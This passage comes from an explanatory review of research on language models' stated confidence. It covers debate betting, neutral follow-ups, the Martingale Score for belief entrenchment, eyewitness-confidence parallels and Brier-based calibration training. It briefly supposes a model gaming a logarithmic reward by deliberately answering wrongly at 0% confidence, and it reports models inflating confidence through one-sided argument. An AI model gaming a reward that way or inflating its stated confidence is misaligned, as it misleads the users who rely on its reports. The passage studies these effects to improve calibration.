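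This argument doesn't require knowing who won each debate, which helps because Prasad and Nguyen's six AI judges were unanimous on only 38.3% of the debates and gave the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the wins. Even if that side had an advantage, the correct average confidence would still be 50%, because each debate had one model on each side.

In 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7%), both sides ended with bets above 75%. The two models had not seen the same speeches, so both could have had good reason to expect to win, and Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this a logical impossibility. But calibrated debaters could not be in this position so often. If the 120 closing bets average 50%, at most 80 of them can be above 75%, and calibrated debaters would lose at most a quarter of those, or 20. Each debate in which both sides bet above 75% produces one such loss, so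 calibrated debaters would have at most about 20 of these debates, allowing for chance.

When identical copies debated with no mention of 50%, the count was 21 of 60, close to what calibrated debaters could produce. The evidence of error in those debates is the average bet of 75.2%.

The bets may also not be pure estimates of probability. According to the rules in the appendix, a winner receives its own bet plus its opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. If *p* is the chance of winning, *x* the model's bet and *y* the opponent's, and the winner's payment is all profit, the expected gain is

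$$p(x+y)-(1-p)x=(2p-1)x+py.$$

A model maximising this should bet 100 whenever its chance of winning is above one half. If the winner's own bet counts as a returned stake and not as winnings, betting more gains the model nothing, so it should bet 0. Neither strategy fits the models' moderate bets, and o3-mini bet exactly 50 when told its chance was 50%, so the models probably treated the bets as probabilities. Their private explanations mostly support this. A separate model compared the bets with the explanations that included a figure, and found that the two disagreed in only 9.4% of cases in the main experiment. This rose to 20.4% when bets were public.

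### Confidence in winning and confidence in being right

A model can bet heavily on winning a debate while defending a position it would not endorse if asked directly, just as a lawyer can expect to win a case while doubting the client's story. The motions were also policy questions with no agreed right answers. The debates therefore can't show that a model becomes more confident in something false.

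Choice-supportive bias can't explain the rise either, because the researchers assigned the positions. The instructions for the speeches are a more likely cause. In the opening, the model had to present arguments and show why they supported its side. The rebuttal instructions added sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win". In the closing speech, the model had to list gaps in the opponent's case and explain why any losses didn't matter. Before each later bet, a model had just written that it was winning and had not yet seen the opponent write the same.

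If that is the cause, the result is relevant to wrong answers, since a model that defends a mistake also fills its context with one-sided text. The model's share of the speeches it had seen fell from all of them at the first bet to three out of five at the last, so having more of its own text than the opponent's isn't enough to explain the rise. Prasad and Nguyen could have tested the explanation by also asking for a bet before each speech, once the model had read the opponent's latest argument but before it replied.

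Human debaters also come to favour the side they have to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, before the debates began, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side. They were also more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win, a prediction that didn't depend on their opinion of their own skill. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation.

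The payment rule in that study rewarded debaters for reporting their probabilities honestly. A debater who thought the chance was 70% would win the prize 79% of the time by reporting 70, and 70% of the time by reporting 100. Both effects were about as large after the hour-long debate as before it, whereas the models' bets kept rising from round to round. Prasad and Nguyen did not ask their models about facts, so they can't say whether arguing a side also changes what a model reports as true.

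In two other studies, models debated questions that did have right answers. *CRAwDAD* told its models to be confident, and they lost no confidence when defending their answers. Their stated confidence never fell below 60%. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied debates about whether source texts supported particular claims. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with correctness. Answers with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those with 60% to 70% confidence. Confidence therefore tended to persist regardless of accuracy, though a correlation can't show whether it rose.

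### Neutral requests for more detail

In a test closer to an ordinary conversation, Harshavardhan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 a question and then four follow-ups, such as "What are the key reasons behind your answer?" Harshavardhan calls any resulting change in confidence self-anchoring calibration drift, and predicted before collecting the data that stated confidence would rise. As a control, the models answered the same question in five fresh sessions.

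The table gives the average change from the first turn to the fifth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Factual questions | Technical questions | Open-ended questions | All questions | Fresh sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.094 | −0.032 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.000 | −0.004 | +0.026 | +0.007 | −0.006 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.001 | +0.002 |

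The predicted rise in confidence did not appear. The only statistically significant overall change was a fall in Claude's confidence. This result (*p* = 0.029) would not be significant after a simple correction for testing three models, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Nearly all of the fall came from five open-ended questions, on which Claude's confidence dropped from about 87% to about 78%.

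The study is weak evidence that elaboration leaves confidence in wrong answers unchanged. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in these conversations, five of each type. Confidence on the factual and technical questions was already between 98% and 100%, so it could rise by only a point or two. Confidence on the open-ended questions had more room to rise, but those questions had no single right answer, so a rise would not have shown a model becoming more confident in a clearly wrong one.

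One follow-up in every conversation, "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", also wasn't neutral. It asks the model to describe its doubts, which might have lowered Claude's confidence. According to the paper, the confidence figures came from this question. But the question doesn't ask for a number, and it appeared only once in each conversation, so it couldn't have produced both a first and a fifth figure. It is therefore unclear how the figures were obtained.

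The calibration results have further problems. Harshavardhan reports that Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) changed significantly across the five turns, with an *F* statistic of 22.77 on 4 and 56 degrees of freedom and an effect size (η²) of 0.791. The effect size should follow from the other three numbers:

$$\eta^2=\frac{df_1F}{df_1F+df_2}=\frac{4\times22.77}{4\times22.77+56}\approx0.62$$

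With 2 and 12 degrees of freedom, the formula gives 0.791. The same values also reproduce the reported effect sizes for the other two models. These degrees of freedom fit a comparison of three groups of five questions, so the tests probably compared question types. If so, a significant result would not mean that calibration changed during the conversation.

The paper's description of GPT-5.2 as increasingly miscalibrated also depends on which turns are compared. Its ECE was 0.355 at the first turn and 0.629 at the fifth, but 0.059 at the fourth. The main text describes Gemini's ECE as flat, but in the appendix it falls to 0.066 at the fourth turn.

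Witnesses who answer the same questions repeatedly can become more confident in wrong details. Harshavardhan's experiment is the closest equivalent for models, but a better experiment would use factual questions on which the models start with, say, 60% or 70% confidence.

The format of a conversation can also affect stated confidence, even when the information stays the same. Zhang, Yang and colleagues gave models the clues to a guessing game either over several turns or in one summary. Accuracy hardly changed. In the game about cities, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence averaged 87% when the clues came over several turns and 73% when they came in a summary. The larger Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern, averaging 81% over several turns and 88% with a summary. A higher or lower figure late in a conversation may therefore be partly due to the format.

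### The Martingale Score

A third approach tests whether the direction of a model's next change of mind is predictable. It should not be, because someone who expects to become more convinced whatever the evidence shows should already be more convinced.

In the earlier example of an adviser who is right 70% of the time, a model that is 75% confident should move to 87.5% if the adviser agrees and to 56.25% if the adviser disagrees. Those replies have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the two results, weighted by how likely they are, average exactly 75%. The model's belief will change, but its expected change is zero:

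$$E[b_{\text{posterior}}-b_{\text{prior}}\mid b_{\text{prior}}]=0$$

Here *b*<sub>prior</sub> is the belief before the evidence and *b*<sub>posterior</sub> the belief after it. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fitted a straight line to the relation between a belief and its later change:

$$b_{\text{posterior}}-b_{\text{prior}}=\beta_0+M\,b_{\text{prior}}+\varepsilon$$

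The slope *M*, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for an ideal Bayesian, apart from chance variation. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

For example, suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions and ends with 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, so every belief has moved further in the direction it already leaned. To get the slope, *M*, we subtract the average starting belief, 0.5, from each starting belief, multiply each difference by the matching change, and add the products. We then divide by the sum of the squared differences, which gives 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2.

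He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from the discussion forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine-learning conference would accept particular papers. The table gives the score per reasoning step when the models reasoned step by step without a system prompt.

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | +0.067 | +0.073 |
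| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021 | +0.050 | +0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034 | +0.116 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076 | +0.121 | +0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035 | +0.142 | +0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018 | +0.104 | +0.082 |

All of these except GPT-4o's forecasting score are significantly above zero. Across three system-prompt conditions, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. The effect can add up over several steps. If beliefs kept moving away from 50% at the ChangeMyView average rate of about 0.10 per step, a belief of 80% would reach about 90% after three steps.

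The beliefs in this study are GPT-4o's estimates as an outside observer, not the models' own confidence reports. GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and gave an estimate after every step. Two human raters largely agreed with its estimates on about 20 questions each, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. But a one-sided argument could sway both GPT-4o and the human raters, so the score may partly measure how persuasive the reasoning is.

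A positive slope can also come from a first estimate that is too cautious. Suppose the observer starts at 60% in cases where the model's leaning is right 70% of the time. A later move to 70% is a correction, but it raises the slope just as entrenchment would. Random errors in the first estimate lower the slope, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to fall afterward. The true slope could therefore be smaller or larger than the measured one.

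As a check, the researchers sometimes told the models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have raised the score. It did on forecasting questions, but on paper acceptance it produced the only three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3. The average of 0.086 that He and colleagues report for this task ignores minus signs. With them, the average is 0.057.

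On forecasting questions, model-prompt combinations with scores further from zero tended to forecast less accurately. On paper acceptance, He and colleagues found no such relation. Even with entrenchment, beliefs moved slightly towards the truth on average.

A model can get a positive score even if its confidence in wrong answers falls. Suppose it starts with 80% confidence in each of a group of answers, and 80% of them are right. If reasoning raises its confidence by 5 points on the right answers and lowers it by 5 on the wrong ones, the average change is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or +3 points. A similar pattern at other confidence levels would produce a positive slope, even though the model had become less confident in every wrong answer.

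*DERELAB* (2026) tested more directly whether models resist evidence against their current conclusion. It used logic problems in which later information can overturn an earlier conclusion, as when a rule turns out to have an exception. Models showed significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Similarly, the least entrenched model overall in He and colleagues' study was DeepSeek R1, the only one they tested that was built to reason at length.

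### Comparing the three designs

| | Debates | Neutral follow-ups | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the position | The researchers | The model | The model |
| What the model wrote between measurements | Arguments for its side | More detail about its answer | Reasoning towards an answer |
| What the number measured | The model's estimate of its chance of winning | The model's confidence in its answer | An outside model's belief |
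| Average result | Up 7 to 11 points in the four main versions | No general rise | Usually more extreme |

Confidence rose most clearly where researchers had told the models to write one-sided text, so one-sided text is a plausible cause of the rise. He et al. partially tested this explanation by also having two copies of a model argue opposite sides while the observer read both. On forecasting questions, the average score was −0.01 with debate and +0.04 with step-by-step reasoning, and none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. On paper acceptance, though, the average was higher with debate (0.14) than with step-by-step reasoning (0.06). These results don't settle whether one-sided text causes the rise, and the scores are hard to compare because the steps in the two methods may differ in length.

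The studies also measure different kinds of change. The Martingale Score measures whether changes in belief depend on the starting belief, so it would be zero if every belief rose by 10 points, even though an ideal Bayesian would not expect such a rise. In the debates where models knew their chance was 50%, the models with the lowest first bets raised them most. Applying the score's formula to the ten models' average first and last bets gives a slope of about −0.7, the opposite of entrenchment, even though the average bet rose by 7 points.

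Debaters' growing confidence is also consistent with the finding that a user's objection can lower stated confidence. A debate opponent will disagree whether or not the model's case is good, so the disagreement itself isn't evidence against that case, and only the quality of the opponent's arguments should affect the model's bet. A user who objects has usually noticed something wrong, or at least wasn't assigned to disagree.

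## Ways to keep confidence reports from inflating

Police can keep a witness's reported confidence from inflating by recording it at the first identification, before anyone comments on the choice. A user can do much the same with a language model by asking for its confidence once, before any discussion, and keeping that figure. Neither step corrects a first report that is already too high. Training that rewards accurate confidence can correct this in models, at least on single questions.

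### Recording a witness's first report

When Ronald Cotton stood trial for rape in 1985, the victim, Jennifer Thompson, was confident that he was her attacker. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that Thompson had been much less sure at the start. She hesitated over the first photographs for nearly five minutes, then said "I think this is the guy". The police later gave her confirming feedback, and in 2000 she wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked him.

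Wixted and Wells describe five "pristine" conditions for a sound lineup. The lineup contains only one suspect, and the others (fillers) are people the police know are innocent. The suspect doesn't stand out. The witness is told that the culprit may not be there. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect, and records the witness's confidence as soon as the witness makes an identification.

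An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't reveal, by smiling or saying "Good", that the witness picked the suspect. But Smalarz points out that witnesses may still work this out if prosecutors later charge that person, so the timing of the confidence record matters too. A second lineup is a poor substitute for a missing record. Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019) note in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* that witnesses tend to stay with their first choice even when it is wrong.

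US police have adopted these reforms unevenly. In a 2020 National Policing Institute survey, 84% of agencies that used photo lineups collected confidence statements. Only 22.3% of the agencies approached responded, so the true share may differ. In a 2013 survey, 31% of agencies had lineups run by someone who didn't know who the suspect was. If the officer does know, even an immediate confidence statement may be inflated.

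### How well first reports predict accuracy

From 2015 onwards, John Wixted and others argued that a witness's first confidence report, made under good conditions, is highly informative about accuracy, contrary to the common view that confidence is a poor guide to it. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, tested this with data from an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues. The experiment's 6,230 participants saw a mock crime from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet, tried to pick the culprit from six faces and immediately rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

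The percentages below come from Wixted and Mickes's counts. Lineups without the culprit had no designated suspect, so Wixted and Mickes treated one sixth of the picks from those lineups as picks of an innocent suspect.

| Stated confidence | Share right, among picks of a suspect | Share right, among all picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 83% | 35% |
| 70–80 | 92% | 56% |
| 90–100 | 98% | 81% |

A court needs the middle column, because the police know that fillers are innocent and won't charge them. The last column is the fairer comparison with a language model, since nobody marks a model's wrong answers in advance. By that standard, the most confident witnesses were somewhat overconfident, but confidence still separated right picks from wrong ones well.

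A field study of 348 witnesses in Houston gave a similar result for real crimes. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate accuracy. They estimated that high-confidence picks of a suspect would be about 97% accurate if half the lineups contained the culprit. Using the same model, they estimated that only 35% did, which lowers the accuracy to about 95% by Bayes' rule.

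Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, accept that first reports are useful but think some researchers have overstated their value. For example, they dispute the claim that witnesses in DNA exoneration cases were nearly always unsure at first. In 161 such trials, 34 witnesses (21%) testified that they had initially been uncertain, and the police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four cases. Most evidence about these first reports therefore comes from witnesses' later memories of how certain they were, and feedback distorts those memories.

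Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that a witness's memory can change before the first lineup. A shop clerk who sees a suspect's photograph in a newspaper may pick that face with high confidence because of the photograph. In one study that Berkowitz and colleagues cite, people who were bad at recognising faces were right roughly 60% of the time when they stated 100% confidence.

Poor viewing conditions are the most disputed exception. In the Ayala data, high-confidence picks of a suspect were still 89% accurate at 210 feet, but in another experiment, accuracy fell to 63% at 20 metres. Both percentages are imprecise because they come from only 33 and 19 high-confidence picks, respectively. Wixted and Mickes reply that witnesses rarely state high confidence after such a poor view, but that is little help to a court hearing one of these rare witnesses.

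Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, showed 1,055 children and adults a theft through virtual-reality headsets. High confidence did not predict high accuracy, whether participants saw the culprits for 6 seconds or 34. Memory was weak in every group, and the researchers could not plot the relation between confidence and accuracy for adults because too few of them were highly confident.

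First reports are also less reliable when the police show the witness a single person, a procedure called a showup. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) cites live experiments in which high-confidence identifications were 75% to 90% accurate. In the paper's own test of 229 visitors to a science festival, identifications that were both confident and quick were more likely to be right.

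### Thinking about certainty before feedback

An early question might also protect the witness's memory from distortion by later feedback. Wells and Bradfield tested this in *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections* (1999), with 156 witnesses who had all picked the wrong person. Before hearing any feedback, some spent three minutes thinking privately about how certain they were, how good their view had been or how much attention they had paid.

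Wells and colleagues later wrote that this instruction "largely erased" the feedback effect. Smalarz describes the result more cautiously, saying that the instruction reduced the effect on some questions but not all. In a 2009 experiment by Quinlivan and colleagues, asking witnesses how certain they were before giving them feedback protected them only partly, and the feedback effect rebounded after a week.

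Smalarz tried a stronger version, filming witnesses as they answered several questions aloud before any feedback. Some of the people who later judged the witnesses' testimony also saw these films. The films did not appear to help, but in that experiment feedback had not made the judges worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, so there was little for the films to correct.

A written record is therefore the safer protection. It preserves the first report even if the witness later remembers having been surer.

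### Keeping a model's first figure

A user or developer can ask a language model for a confidence figure right after it answers, in a copy of the conversation, and store that figure. If the model later changes its answer, the new answer needs its own figure, because the stored one refers to the old answer.

Experiments on what raises confidence support this rule. Gemma 3 12B became more confident in its first choice only when it could see that choice. Models also bet more on winning a debate as they wrote more speeches for their side. Neither effect can change a stored figure. But these experiments don't show that stored figures predict accuracy better than later ones. To test that, researchers could collect both from the same conversations and score them against the right answers.

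The analogy with witnesses is weakest for the first report. Under good lineup procedures, witnesses' initial confidence tracks accuracy fairly well, but some models, such as GPT-5.6-sol, are overconfident before any conversation begins, so storing their first confidence figures would preserve the error.

A model that first considers what could be wrong with its answer may give a more accurate confidence figure than one that responds at once. The useful time to ask for the figure is after this check but before the model starts arguing for its answer.

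### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The part they subtract is the Brier score for that answer. For a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

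| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Going from 70% to 100% gains the model 0.09 points when it is right but costs 0.51 when it is wrong. Honesty pays best at any other probability too. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward works out as

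$$E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term disappears when the model states its true chance of being right, and the first grows as its answers get better. The score needs the point for a right answer because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Some penalties that encourage honest probabilities don't work here. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Under it, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

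Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. With the ordinary reward, the model got 63.0% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right and had an ECE of 0.03. In a separate test on mathematics, the ECE was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the new one.

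Most of the improvement on the paragraph questions came from lowering the average stated confidence. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24, and the trained model's was 0.21. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was still 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

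After answering, the trained model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then gave its confidence figure. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on the paragraph questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Having the model with ordinary training write the analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis therefore helped, but the reward mattered much more.

Damani and colleagues tested the method only on single questions. The model's answer was already in its context when it stated its confidence, so the training could correct for any immediate effect of commitment. But the tests didn't include follow-up turns in which a user asked for an explanation or objected. MTCal, the separate network that scores answers, has been tested with such follow-ups, but it doesn't change the confidence the model states.

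Developers could apply the same reward to the confidence figures a model gives after a user challenges its answer. The challenges in training would need to be realistic, because the right response depends on how often users who object are correct. If the challenges were random, the model would learn to ignore them.

### When later evidence is real

A stored confidence figure becomes wrong as soon as good new evidence appears in the conversation. Suppose a model is 75% confident in an answer and an independent adviser who is right 95% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to about 14%, so a user who relies on the stored 75% would be badly misled.

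The Brier score can be used to roughly compare the error from keeping the first confidence figure with the error from inflation. Stating *q* when the true chance is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the average score, so an unjustified rise of 21 points, as in the Gemma experiment, adds 0.044. Keeping 75% whatever the adviser says adds 0.023 on average if the adviser is right 70% of the time, but 0.143 if the adviser is right 95% of the time. Keeping the first figure therefore adds less error than the inflation it prevents when later evidence is weak, and more when it is strong.

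It is sensible to keep the first confidence figure as a record and to change the current estimate only for a specific reason, such as a document or a calculation, and not because of a request to elaborate. The user could also give the model the question and the new evidence in a fresh conversation, without its earlier answer. This removes the boost from seeing that answer but doesn't guarantee a correct update, since Gemma gave too much weight to an adviser's disagreement even when its first answer was hidden.

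### Reviewing work in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model finds more mistakes when it reviews work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

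Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that were planted errors) and recall (the share of planted errors the model found):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

| Review | What the model saw | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
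| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The paper's first version, from March 2026, reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later withdrew much of that claim. The fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs, and Song excluded one run of the single same-session review because its records might not be the model's own output. In the corrected analysis, only the fresh session's lead over the second same-session review is statistically reliable (*p* = 0.004; for the lead over a single same-session review, *p* = 0.26).

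Song concludes that a second review helps if it takes place in a fresh session. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because each fresh-session review was the only review. A simpler reading is that one review works about equally well in the same session or a fresh one, and that a second review in the same session makes things worse. To test Song's conclusion, a researcher would have to add a fresh-session review after a same-session review and count the extra errors it found.

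The design also can't show why a fresh session might help. A fresh session removes the sign that the model wrote the work, removes the earlier conversation, including any reasoning, and shortens the context. The fresh sessions also reviewed in English and the others in Korean, which might have helped or hurt their scores. A cleaner experiment would separately vary whether the work is labelled as the model's own or someone else's and whether the earlier reasoning is included.

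The comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues shows that the authorship cue alone raises confidence. A fresh session that presents the answer without saying who wrote it should avoid that boost. Song's experiment doesn't test this because it measured error detection, not confidence. The errors were also planted, so the model had never argued for them.

A new session still relies on the same model's knowledge. When Song used fresh sessions to review the paper itself, the first found 15 errors but missed seven references with wrong or invented author names, which another session caught. Despite both reviews, the paper's first version attributed two figures to Tsui that don't appear in Tsui's paper.
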